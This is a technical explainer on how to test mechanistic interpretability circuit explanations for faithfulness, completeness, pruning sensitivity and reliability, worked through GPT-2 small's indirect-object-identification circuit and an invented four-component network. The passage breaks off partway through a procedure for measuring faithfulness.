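# Testing whether interpretability evidence is valid: faithfulness, completeness, pruning sensitivity and reliability

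## What a circuit explanation claims and how it can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as a language model correctly finishing a certain kind of sentence, and tries to find the parts of the network that produce it and the steps they carry out. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, and that knowledge of the internals might help people predict and control it. The explanations can only help if they are true, and it is fairly easy to produce a plausible one that is wrong.

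### Parts that share a stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head "attends" to an earlier token when it draws information from that token's position. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

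None of these parts hands its output directly to the next one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a shared channel, the residual stream, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds its result. After two layers the stream at a given position is just a sum:

embedding + attention output 1 + MLP output 1 + attention output 2 + MLP output 2

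At the end, the network converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one attention head's term and run the rest of the network on the altered sum, so the change spreads to later parts. A component is any part that a researcher can remove or replace on its own in this way: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a feature that a second network has learned to detect.

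A circuit is a subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that supposedly produces a given behaviour. Everything in the network outside the circuit is the complement. The statement "these 26 heads produce this behaviour" combines several claims, including that the circuit can do the job when the complement contributes no relevant information, and that the complement has no other parts that the model also uses for the job. Researchers usually also give each component a role ("this head copies names"), and the roles can be wrong even when the list of heads is right. The claim is also relative to a set of inputs, a way of measuring the behaviour and a way of switching the complement off, and changing any of these may change whether the claim holds.

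### One sentence and its corrupted counterpart

The field's usual worked example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling them with random names, places and objects that were each one token long.

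The main measure is the logit difference, in this example the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive difference means the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's average probability was only 49%, but many other words could also come next.

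In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer, because the difference cancels whatever raises both answers equally. For example, a head that contributes only "a name comes next" raises the logits for Mary and John by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference. Rai, Zhou and colleagues add that raw probability can miss components that push against the right answer, and GPT-2 small has some of those.

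Wang and colleagues paired the original sentence with a corrupted one that keeps the template but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The grammar is the same and a name still fits at the end, but no name occurs twice, so nothing singles out one of them as the answer. If a head outputs something on the original sentence but not on the corrupted one, that output is a good candidate for the information the task needs.

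### Ablation and patching

Ablation means replacing a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) to remove the information it carries. For example, the component could be a head that copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0, which is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the head's average output as if it were a constant, so removing it can break computations unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

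Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many sentences. The average keeps what the sentences have in common (a name belongs here) and loses what varies between them (which name). Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the fact of the repetition, which is a large part of the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over corrupted sentences, separately for each template. Had they used IOI sentences, the ablated heads outside the circuit could still have contributed to the task, and the circuit would have looked better than it was.

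An average can also be a value that the head never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre, where there are no real activations. Resample ablation avoids this by running the model on a single corrupted sentence and copying the head's output from that run. But the copied output brings in information from the corrupted sentence, in this case about Anna, Peter and Susan. The result depends on which sentence the researcher drew, so a general conclusion requires averaging over many draws.

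Resample ablation is one case of a broader technique called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the Mary sentence and the corrupted sentence, storing the activations from both, then reruns it on one sentence, replacing a chosen component's activation with the one stored from the other sentence. The component's effect is the resulting change in logit difference.

This can be done in two directions. In noising, the model runs on the Mary sentence while one head gets its output from the corrupted sentence. If the logit difference falls sharply, the model needed that head. In denoising, the model runs on the corrupted sentence while one head gets its output from the Mary sentence. If the logit difference rises, that head is enough to restore some of the behaviour. The two methods can give different results. For example, if two heads do the same job, noising either one may change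 almost nothing, while denoising either one restores the answer.

Path patching is a narrower version that changes only what one component passes to another along a chosen route and holds the other attention heads at their original values. Wang and colleagues used it to find their circuit. They first looked for heads with a large direct effect on the logit difference, then for the heads that influenced those, and so on back towards the input.

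### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues identified a set of 26 heads in seven classes, which together detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and output the other name. Three duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition. Four induction heads also signal it, using the word after the first "John" and input from two previous-token heads. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns three name-mover heads away from John, so that they attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Two negative name-mover heads make the name they attend to less likely to be the output; Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's predictions. The remaining eight are backup name-mover heads, which take over the copying when the regular name movers are removed. The researchers discovered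 them when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Patching can test the roles an explanation assigns to a circuit's components as well as the list of components. The S-inhibition heads could be transmitting which name is repeated or where in the sentence it stands. Wang and colleagues built sentences that varied the two separately, then patched in the four heads' outputs from those sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the name was random but the position was right, and to −0.99 when the name was right but the position was inverted, which means the model preferred "John". The heads therefore transmit both signals, and position has the larger effect. Attention patterns could not have revealed this, because they show where a head draws information from but not what it passes on.

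The researchers never ablated the MLP layers in their circuit tests. When they separately knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The claim that "26 heads perform IOI" therefore means only that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads account for most of its performance on the task when the MLP layers are running normally.

### Attribution graphs

The IOI circuit covers a family of sentences and treats each head as a unit. A newer kind of explanation, the attribution graph, covers a single prompt in much finer parts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers from learned features. Only a few features are active at any one time, and many match a concept that people recognise. The graph's nodes are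 these features, the input tokens and the possible outputs, and its edges give the direct influence of one node on another. The features reproduce the MLP outputs imperfectly. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder led to the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The graph therefore also has error nodes, which carry whatever the features miss. No edges lead into an error node, so the graph cannot explain where its contents came from. The method also freezes the attention patterns at their values on that prompt, so it does not explain why the model attended where it did. With the errors added back, the reconstruction gives exactly the original output, but this match is guaranteed by construction and is no evidence that the features work the way the model does. Ameisen and colleagues warn of this and check their graphs by perturbing features in the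 original model. The raw graphs can run to millions of edges, so researchers prune them before reading them. An open-source package, *circuit-tracer*, builds graphs of this kind for models that already have trained transcoders.

### Plausible explanations and true ones

The repeated-names account of IOI is appealing because it is roughly how a person would explain the answer, but that is not evidence about how GPT-2 small produces it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached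 it.

An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights input words as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false.

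Experts cannot simply grade the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation, and that for the same reason nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to compare against. Correct explanations are usually known only for specially built test networks. For other networks, the remaining option is to work out what would follow if the explanation were true, then intervene on the network to see whether it does. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to pass perfectly, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They prefer measures of degree, which could show that an explanation is good enough for a certain task or range of inputs.

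Wang and colleagues had a similar aim when they judged the IOI circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They use "faithfulness" much more narrowly than Jacovi and Goldberg do, to mean only that the circuit performs the task about as well as the whole model. Circuit researchers generally use the word in this sense. Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary components.

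Two other worries, sensitivity to pruning choices and instability across runs and inputs, got less attention in 2022. Wang and colleagues chose their eight backup heads with a 2% cut-off on effect size, which they called arbitrary, and said the exact choice made little difference to the circuit's behaviour. When later researchers automated the search for circuits, such cut-offs determined far more of the result. Barez and colleagues list sensitivity to the threshold and to the order of pruning among the weaknesses of ACDC, an automatic method that tests connections one at a time and cuts those with little effect. They also treat stability across random seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs as a separate dimension of evaluation.

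Researchers can test a circuit against four criteria. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. Completeness is whether the circuit contains every component the model uses for the behaviour, including backups. Pruning sensitivity is how much the circuit and its scores change with the threshold, size limit or order used to remove components. Reliability is how consistently the discovery procedure returns the same circuit and scores when repeated with new samples, seeds or wordings.

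## How the four criteria differ on one small network

A circuit can do well on one of the four criteria and badly on another. The reason is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand, where the correct circuit is known from the start. The network below is invented, so its numbers only illustrate the definitions.

### The invented network

The network has four components: A1, A2, B and N. Its score is 3 points if A1, A2 or both are active, plus 1 point if B is active. N has no effect. This score corresponds to the logit difference in IOI. Ablating a component makes it inactive, so we don't have to choose a replacement value.

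F(C) is the score when the components in circuit C are active and all the others are inactive. M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, so F(M) = 4 and F(∅) = 0.

A1 and A2 are redundant, much like the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues reason from a similar case, a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one to succeed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a transformer that behaves this way in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. It has one layer and two attention heads that each output 1 when active. The sum of their outputs, x, passes through 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is 1 if either or both heads are active, and 0 if neither is.

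### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's score that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this ratio, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) adopted it for a benchmark that compares interpretability methods. A value of 0 means the circuit scores the same as the empty circuit, and 1 means it scores the same as the full model. Subtracting F(∅) matters when the fully ablated model has a nonzero score. For example, if the empty circuit scores 2 and the full model scores 4, a circuit that scores 3 recovers half of the difference, but without the subtraction the ratio would be three quarters.

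Wang and colleagues instead use the difference |F(M) − F(C)|. This is easy to interpret on a single task, but because it is measured in points, a gap of 1 can be large on one task and trivial on another.

The circuit {A1, B} scores 4, so its faithfulness is 1. The circuit {A1, A2} scores 3, so its faithfulness is 0.75. Both have two components, so size doesn't explain the difference. The circuit {A1, B} is better by this criterion, but its score doesn't show that A2 is missing, because A1 compensates for its absence.

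Several circuits can also share a perfect score. Of the 16 possible circuits in this network, counting the empty one, six have a faithfulness of 1. These six contain B and at least one of A1 and A2, with or without N. In real models, the score also depends on the choice of ablation, and Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that when two circuits are the same size, the one that reproduces the model's answers less well can have the higher faithfulness.

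### Completeness

To test completeness, the researcher ablates the same components in the circuit and in the full model, then compares the scores:

incompleteness score = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

K is any subset of the circuit C, and C \ K is the circuit without K. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing K should lower both scores by similar amounts. Wang and colleagues require the gap between the scores to be small for every K, so the result depends on the K with the largest gap.

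For {A1, B}, the gap is largest when K = {A1}. Removing A1 from both leaves the circuit with B, which scores 1, and the full model with A2 and B, which score 4, so the gap is 3. For {A1, A2}, the gap is 1 for every K, because B is the only useful component the circuit lacks.

| Circuit | Score | Faithfulness | Worst incompleteness score | Faithfulness of the complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A1, B} | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
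| {A1, A2} | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| {B} | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| {A1, A2, B} | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {A1, A2, B, N} | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Faithfulness and completeness therefore rank {A1, B} and {A1, A2} in opposite orders. Which ranking matters more depends on what the circuit is for. {A1, B} is enough to account for the model's score when the model is intact. But ablating A1 and B to switch the behaviour off would leave the model with 3 of its 4 points, while ablating A1 and A2 would leave it with 1.

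Faithfulness and completeness are not fully separate. Niels and Iván point out in a critique of the formulas used by Wang and colleagues that when K is empty, the incompleteness score is just |F(C) − F(M)|, so a circuit has to be faithful to count as complete. The score of 1 for {A1, A2} comes entirely from this faithfulness gap. The circuit {A1, B} has a gap of 0 when K is empty and 3 when K = {A1}, which is the pattern a hidden backup produces. A worst-case score is easier to interpret if the researcher also reports the gap for empty K.

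Niels and Iván also show that a high incompleteness score doesn't always mean something is missing. In their example, one component does the whole task while two others output −1 and +1, which cancel. A circuit that includes the first component and the +1 component but not the −1 component fails the completeness test, and removing the +1 component makes it pass.

At the other extreme, K can be the whole circuit. The circuit side of the comparison is then empty, and the test measures how well the complement performs alone. *Sparse Feature Circuits* and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) both measure completeness this way, by computing the faithfulness ratio for the complement. Under this definition a perfect circuit has a "completeness" of 0, so scores from papers that use different definitions can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues also remove the whole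 circuit, citing concerns that sampling too few subsets gives unreliable estimates. This also takes far less computation than testing every subset, since a circuit with 26 components has about 67 million.

Ablating the whole circuit is the quicker test, but it can miss a backup. Suppose A2 worked only when B was active. {A1, B} would still have a faithfulness of 1, but ablating both components would also disable A2, so the complement would score 0 and the circuit would look complete. Ablating only A1 would still reveal the missing backup, because the full model would keep 4 points and the circuit only 1.

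*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about another toy network, reports a similar benefit from testing the parts outside the circuit. Several candidate circuits had perfect scores on tests of the circuit's own effect, but one of them scored best on tests of the effect of everything else.

Neither faithfulness nor completeness penalises a circuit for including N. For that, Wang and colleagues use minimality. For each component v, they look for a subset K of the rest of the circuit that makes this quantity large:

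minimality score = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

This score is the effect of removing v after K has been removed. It is always 0 for N. For A1 in {A1, A2, B}, choosing K = {A2} gives a score of 3, because removing A1 then takes the circuit from 4 points to 1. A1 therefore counts as necessary, even though removing it from the intact circuit changes nothing. Only the circuit {A1, A2, B} has perfect faithfulness, no incompleteness and no unnecessary component. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) makes the more general point that many circuits may reach a given faithfulness, but one that is also complete should be relatively unique. The toy network can't confirm this expectation about real models.

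### Pruning

Researchers can list all 16 circuits here, but the number doubles with each added component, so in practice they usually search instead of checking every circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the standard greedy procedure. It starts with the full model, visits the components in some order and removes each one if the remaining circuit is still faithful.

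Suppose the procedure allows no loss and visits N, A1, B and A2 in that order. It removes N, which loses no points, and then A1, which also loses none because A2 is still there. It keeps B because removing it would lose 1 point, and it keeps A2 because removing it would now lose 3. The result is {A2, B}. If A2 had come before A1, the result would have been {A1, B}. In a random order, A1 is as likely to come before A2 as after it, so the procedure returns each circuit half the time and never returns {A1, A2, B}.

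A stricter definition of minimality doesn't ensure that a circuit includes the backups. Hadad and colleagues distinguish several kinds of minimality, the strictest of which requires that no smaller circuit be faithful. {A1, B} and {A2, B} both meet it. {A1, A2, B} doesn't, although it passes the minimality test of Wang and colleagues, which can ablate A2 first to show what A1 contributes. So "minimal" may mean that a circuit has no useless parts, or that the search has removed the backups.

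*LAWFUL* (2026) describes a method that prunes in eight random orders, keeps the smallest circuit and breaks ties by how well the circuit preserves the score. This method can't decide between A1 and A2 here either, because every order gives a two-component circuit that scores 4 points. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that order also matters in real searches with ACDC.

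The other choice is how much loss to tolerate. If the procedure accepts a loss of up to 1 point per step, it also removes B, leaving {A1} or {A2} with a faithfulness of 0.75. If it accepts 3 points per step, it removes everything. The results change only at these two values, so whether the circuit looks sensitive depends on which tolerances the researcher tries. Tolerances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 all give the same results as no tolerance, but 1.1 gives different ones.

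The total loss can be large even when the loss at each step is limited. If ten components each added half a point to the score, a tolerance of 0.5 would let the procedure remove all ten and lose 5 points. ACDC's threshold likewise limits how much each cut may increase the difference between the circuit's output and the full model's. The method in *LAWFUL* instead limits the total loss to a set share of the model's original score.

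Some methods don't depend on order because they score each component separately, with the rest of the model intact. In the invented network, removing A1, A2 or N alone doesn't change the score, while removing B alone lowers it by 1. Keeping only the components whose removal lowers the score gives {B}, with a faithfulness of 0.25. The method discards both A1 and A2, the source of three quarters of the score, because when either is removed alone, the other makes up for it.

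Chen and colleagues found the same thing in their two-head transformer. ACDC kept only one head, and which one depended on the search order. Edge Pruning, a method that learns which connections to keep, also kept only one, and which one depended on its starting values. Edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates each connection's effect while leaving the others in place, found neither head.

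Denoising, which restores components one at a time to a fully ablated network, would find the pair. Restoring A1 or A2 alone adds 3 points, restoring B adds 1 and restoring N adds 0, so the method selects {A1, A2, B}. This works only because either A1 or A2 is enough to add the 3 points. If both were required, restoring either one alone would add nothing, and denoising would miss them. Chen and colleagues therefore combine noising and denoising.

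### Repeating the search

Reliability requires a way to compare the circuits from different runs. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of members the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(C₁, C₂) = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

Overlap can be measured over components or connections. The circuits {A1, B} and {A2, B} share one component out of three, so their overlap is 1/3. Two independent runs in random order return the same circuit half the time (overlap 1) and different circuits the other half (overlap 1/3), so the average overlap is 2/3. If the procedure allows a loss of 1 point per step, the possible results are {A1} and {A2}, which share nothing, and the average falls to 1/2.

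Two runs are a weak test because they would agree by luck half the time, while five runs would all agree by luck only one time in 16.

The circuits' scores do not vary here, since every run with no tolerance scores 4. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measure the Jaccard overlap of the circuits across repeated runs and how often each circuit's answer differs from the model's. They also separate variation caused by resampling the data from variation caused by the method's settings. Pruning order is a setting if the researcher chooses it and a source of chance if a random seed does, so the same weakness may show up in a test of pruning sensitivity or a test of reliability.

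Fixing the search order raises the overlap to 1. If the procedure always visits A1 before A2, it always returns {A2, B}, whose worst incompleteness score is still 3. Scoring components one at a time is just as consistent and always returns {B}. A researcher who saw only the overlap would prefer either method to the random-order search, but only the random-order search gives any sign of the redundancy. Combining its two results gives the correct circuit, {A1, A2, B}. In a real model, a combined circuit could also include components that were selected by accident, so it would still need testing.

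High overlap can also hide a real disagreement. If every run kept the same 98 additional components, the overlap between a circuit with A1 and a circuit with A2 would rise from 1/3 to 99/101, or about 0.98, but each circuit would still lack either A1 or A2. Published results can be far less stable than this. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a median overlap of 4% between IOI circuits discovered under different defensible settings.

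The table below sets out the four tests side by side.

| Criterion | What stays fixed | What the researcher varies | Error it can catch | Result in the invented network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit and the test inputs | Whether the complement is active | The circuit cannot do the job alone | {A1, A2} recovers only 0.75 of the score |
| Completeness | The circuit and the test inputs | Which of the circuit's components to ablate, in both circuit and model | The circuit omits a part that the model uses, such as a backup | Ablating A1 leaves {A1, B} 3 points below the model |
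| Pruning sensitivity | The model, the data and the discovery method | The threshold, size limit or order of removal | The circuit depends on an arbitrary setting | Tolerating a loss of 1 point removes B |
| Reliability | The model, the discovery method and its settings | The samples, seeds or wordings | The circuit depends on a chance draw | Random-order runs overlap by 2/3 on average |

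## Which kind of evidence each criterion supplies

Ablating GPT-2 small's name-mover heads and examining their weights give different kinds of evidence, which can be wrong for different reasons. Tests that share a weakness may agree only because they are wrong in the same way.

The most detailed attempt to classify the evidence is Mechanistic Validity, a website about claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M". Its core pages date from May 2026. It sorts 58 existing tests into six families by the kind of signal they produce. The site is a proposal, not a field standard, and its main pages give no author, maintainer or institution. Some of its numbers are unreliable, although the six families don't depend on them. For example, Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* says that ablating the IOI name movers cuts the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.46, whereas Wang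 and colleagues found a drop of only about 5%. The 0.46 is probably the gap between the full model's 3.56 and the circuit's 3.10, both given in Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity*.

### The six families

**Causal** evidence is a change in the model's output after an intervention, such as ablation or patching. It shows whether a component matters for the behaviour. It can miss a component that has a backup, because the output may barely change when the backup takes over. It can also exaggerate a component's importance if the replacement activation is one that the model never produces.

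**Structural** evidence comes from the weights alone. For example, multiplying two of an attention head's weight matrices gives the map from what the head reads to what it writes, which could show that the head is suited to copying names. Backup components can't interfere, because the model isn't run. But the weights only show what a component could do, and the model may never use that ability on real text.

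**Representational** evidence is a match between a component's activations and some property of the input. A researcher might train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a head's output which name occurs twice. If the probe is accurate, the output probably carries that information, but later components may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that the information could be left over from earlier processing, and that a flexible enough probe can do well by fitting noise.

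**Behavioural** evidence comes from comparing outputs, usually the circuit's with the full model's. This directly tests whether the circuit produces the behaviour, but different mechanisms can give the same answers on a finite set of sentences. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025) therefore requires an explanation to match the network's computation at every internal step as well as at the output.

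**Information-theoretic** evidence measures how much a component's activations reveal about a variable, in bits. If "Mary" and "John" are equally likely to be the right answer, a head whose output reveals which one is right carries one bit about the answer. Some methods also separate the information that two heads share from the information that only one has. A large overlap could suggest, without any ablation, that one head is a backup for the other. However, these quantities are hard to estimate for activations with many dimensions, and the model may not use the information.

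**Measurement-theoretic** evidence is about the tests themselves, such as whether a score stays the same with new prompts or seeds. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement-Theoretic Evidence* describes a hypothetical head that seems necessary for IOI, but whose necessity score ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 across subsets of the data. That instability is a reason to give the finding less weight. A stable score can't show that the finding is true, since a test can give the same wrong answer every time.

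One method can produce both representational and causal evidence. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction in the activations that encodes a variable, then changes the activations along that direction. The match between the direction and the variable is representational evidence, and the resulting change in output is causal evidence.

### Faithfulness

Mechanistic Validity classifies faithfulness as both behavioural and causal evidence. Its *Evidence Families* lists faithfulness scores as behavioural, but its *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency* counts them as causal, including the IOI circuit's 87%. Its *D — How to Choose an Instrument* treats ablating everything outside the circuit as causal and the share of the score that the circuit recovers as behavioural. This division fairly describes what the researcher does, but it makes it easy to count one test as two pieces of evidence.

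When counting independent lines of support, it is safer to treat a faithfulness score as causal evidence. Suppose a paper reports that ablating a circuit destroys the behaviour and that the circuit alone reproduces it. Under the site's classification, these results belong to two families of evidence, but both come from ablation, and a poor choice of replacement value could distort both. A behavioural test without ablation would add more, such as using the explanation to predict how the intact model will answer a new kind of sentence.

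Mechanistic Validity's *D01 — Circuit Faithfulness* also reads too much into a high score by treating recovery above 90% as proof that the circuit is both necessary and sufficient. In the invented network, {A1, B} recovers 100% of the score, but ablating it still leaves the model with 3 of its 4 points.

### Completeness

None of the 27 conditions in Mechanistic Validity's *Criteria* is called completeness. One of the behavioural tests could still cover it, since Mechanistic Validity's *Instruments* counts nine of these tests but describes only seven. The other two, D04 and D05, are also missing from the list in Mechanistic Validity's *Behavioral Evidence*, and neither seems to have its own page. There is no evidence that either covers completeness.

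The closest the site comes is a rule in Mechanistic Validity's *G — How to Handle Instrument Disagreement*. If ablating a circuit damages the behaviour but the circuit cannot reproduce the behaviour alone, the circuit is probably incomplete. This rule would catch {B}, which supplies 1 of the 4 points. It would miss the omission of A2 from {A1, B}, because {A1, B} reproduces the behaviour perfectly. In fact, {A1, B} clears the site's minimum scores for both necessity and sufficiency. Ablating it costs 25% of the score, when the minimum is 10%, and it recovers 100% when the minimum is 70%. (The site also requires a comparison with random components, which means little in a network of four.)

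Completeness supplies causal evidence, because both scores the test compares come from ablation. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* similarly treats completeness as a question about the causal effect of everything outside the circuit.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes faithfulness as a metric, whereas completeness and minimality require a search through possible circuits. A completeness test can therefore give a good result just because the researcher never tried a knockout that would have shown the circuit to be incomplete.

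### Pruning sensitivity and reliability

The site's closest entry to pruning is its minimality test, which removes one head at a time and excludes any head whose removal has no effect. Each removal is an intervention, so this is causal evidence. Unlike the minimality test of Wang and colleagues, it never removes a head's backup first, so it would discard at least one of A1 and A2 from {A1, A2, B}. A circuit could therefore fail the test because it includes the backup heads that completeness requires.

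A test of pruning sensitivity varies the procedure and keeps the model fixed, so its evidence is measurement-theoretic. The site has no separate criterion for pruning sensitivity, but it lists threshold sensitivity among the problems that measurement-theoretic evidence can detect. It also classifies a similar test this way, which involves running eight variants of an ablation and reporting how much the score varies.

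Reliability also comes from measurement theory, and the site has a criterion with that name. However, the criterion's pass mark applies to scores, so the random-order search in the invented network would pass easily even though it finds different circuits on different runs.

According to the site, we cannot learn anything directly about the model from measurement-theoretic evidence. That seems slightly too strong, since the instability of the random-order search suggested that the network was redundant. But a noisy method could produce the same pattern, so an ablation test would be needed to determine the cause.

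### The survey's five dimensions

Barez and colleagues sort tests by the question they answer instead of by the kind of signal. They propose five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness is how well a method's importance scores match the effects of actually intervening on the components.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- Stability is whether the findings survive changes in random seed, settings or wording.
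- Causal validity is whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- Human interpretability is whether people can understand and use the explanation, for instance to predict the model's answers to new inputs.

Some of these names are misleading to readers who know the circuit literature. Circuit researchers use "faithfulness" to mean what is here called a "sufficiency score", the circuit's score divided by the full model's, which falls under causal validity. Attribution faithfulness is separate, because a method could estimate every component's individual effect accurately and still select a circuit that cannot perform the task, as happened with {B}.

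The survey also defines completeness differently. One of its measures is the share of inputs on which ablating the circuit's components changes the score by at least some minimum amount. Ablating {A1, B} always lowers the score by 1 point, so if the minimum is 1 or less, the circuit gets the highest possible result on this measure despite lacking A2. The omission does lower the necessity score, which the survey places under causal validity. This score is the share of performance lost when the circuit is ablated, and for {A1, B} it is only 0.25. *Sparse Feature Circuits* measures completeness by the faithfulness of the circuit's complement. Because the empty circuit scores 0 in this network, the necessity score is exactly 1 minus that faithfulness.

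Stability combines pruning sensitivity with reliability, although the survey gives separate formulas for seeds, settings and paraphrases. Separating pruning sensitivity from reliability is useful because they have different remedies. More data can reduce the variation between samples, but it can't determine which threshold a researcher should use.

| Criterion | Mechanistic Validity | Barez and colleagues | Best fit among the six families |
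|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Behavioural on some pages, causal on others | Causal validity, as sufficiency | Causal, with a behavioural comparison |
| Completeness | No criterion of that name | Partly causal validity, as necessity; their "completeness" is a different measure | Causal |
| Pruning sensitivity | No separate criterion; threshold problems come under measurement-theoretic evidence | Stability | Measurement-theoretic |
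| Reliability | Measurement-theoretic, for scores | Stability | Measurement-theoretic |

Neither scheme groups all four criteria under validity testing. Barez and colleagues call their scheme a starting point for standardisation. They accept that other metrics may suit some purposes better and that pass marks may lack a theoretical basis.

### Why agreement across families counts for more

Suppose a researcher ablates GPT-2 small's three name movers, replacing their outputs first with zeros and then with averages, and sees little effect either time. The two tests agree, but the backup heads could have taken over in both. Backup heads don't affect a weight analysis, which could still show that the name movers are suited to copying names. A weight analysis might also pick out a head that is suited to copying but never does any, and an ablation test would help to expose that mistake. If both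 methods implicate a head, it would probably take two unrelated errors for both to be wrong.

The IOI circuit has less of this support than you might expect for such a well-known result, because activation patching was used both to discover and to evaluate it, according to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*. The site's *Philosophy of Science* page calls evaluation by the same method "confirmation" and reserves "corroboration" for a test by an independent method. But the site is inconsistent about what counts as independent. *Philosophy of Science* accepts causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, as an independent check on a circuit found by patching. *Evidence Families* uses the same two methods as its example of tests that share failure modes. The second view is more convincing, because both methods replace activations and observe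 the output.

Counting families isn't enough either, because family labels are only a rough guide to whether tests have different weaknesses. Suppose N, the useless component in the invented network, held a copy of the right answer that no other component read. Its weights could look suited to the task, a probe could recover the answer from its activations, and those activations would carry plenty of information about the answer. Structural, representational and information-theoretic evidence would all point to N, and all three would be misleading because none of them tests whether the network uses the copy. A single ablation would test that, and would show that N does nothing.

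Agreement also needs a sensible measure. The site counts a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.5 between circuits from different families as strong convergence. If a weight analysis found {A1, A2, B} and an ablation search found {A1, B}, the overlap would be 2/3, well above that threshold. The circuits would differ only in A2, the component that the ablation search is likely to miss.

Two methods can also agree because they share a bias. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* adopts the psychologists Campbell and Fiske's (1959) principle that tests of the same thing should agree and tests of different things should not. If two methods pick the same heads for IOI and also for an unrelated task, they may just be finding heads that have large effects regardless of the task.

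The site's own project had the opposite problem. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, a weight analysis and a fast causal method, edge attribution patching, picked sets of components with almost no overlap. The weight analysis may have found abilities that the model doesn't use, the causal method may have missed components that matter, or each may have found something real. One check the site proposes is to patch the components that the weight analysis picked and see whether the output changes. A large effect would show that the causal method had missed something, but a small effect would be harder to interpret because other components might compensate for the patched ones.

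## Measuring faithfulness

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, a researcher ablates everything outside it and checks how much of the behaviour remains. The score is easy to calculate, but deciding how to set up the measurement is harder, because different reasonable choices can give the same circuit very different scores.

### The procedure

1. Choose the behaviour, the prompts and the measure, such as the logit difference on IOI sentences.
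2. Choose the ablation, meaning which parts to replace and what to replace them with.
3. Run the full model on the prompts, then run it again with the complement ablated.
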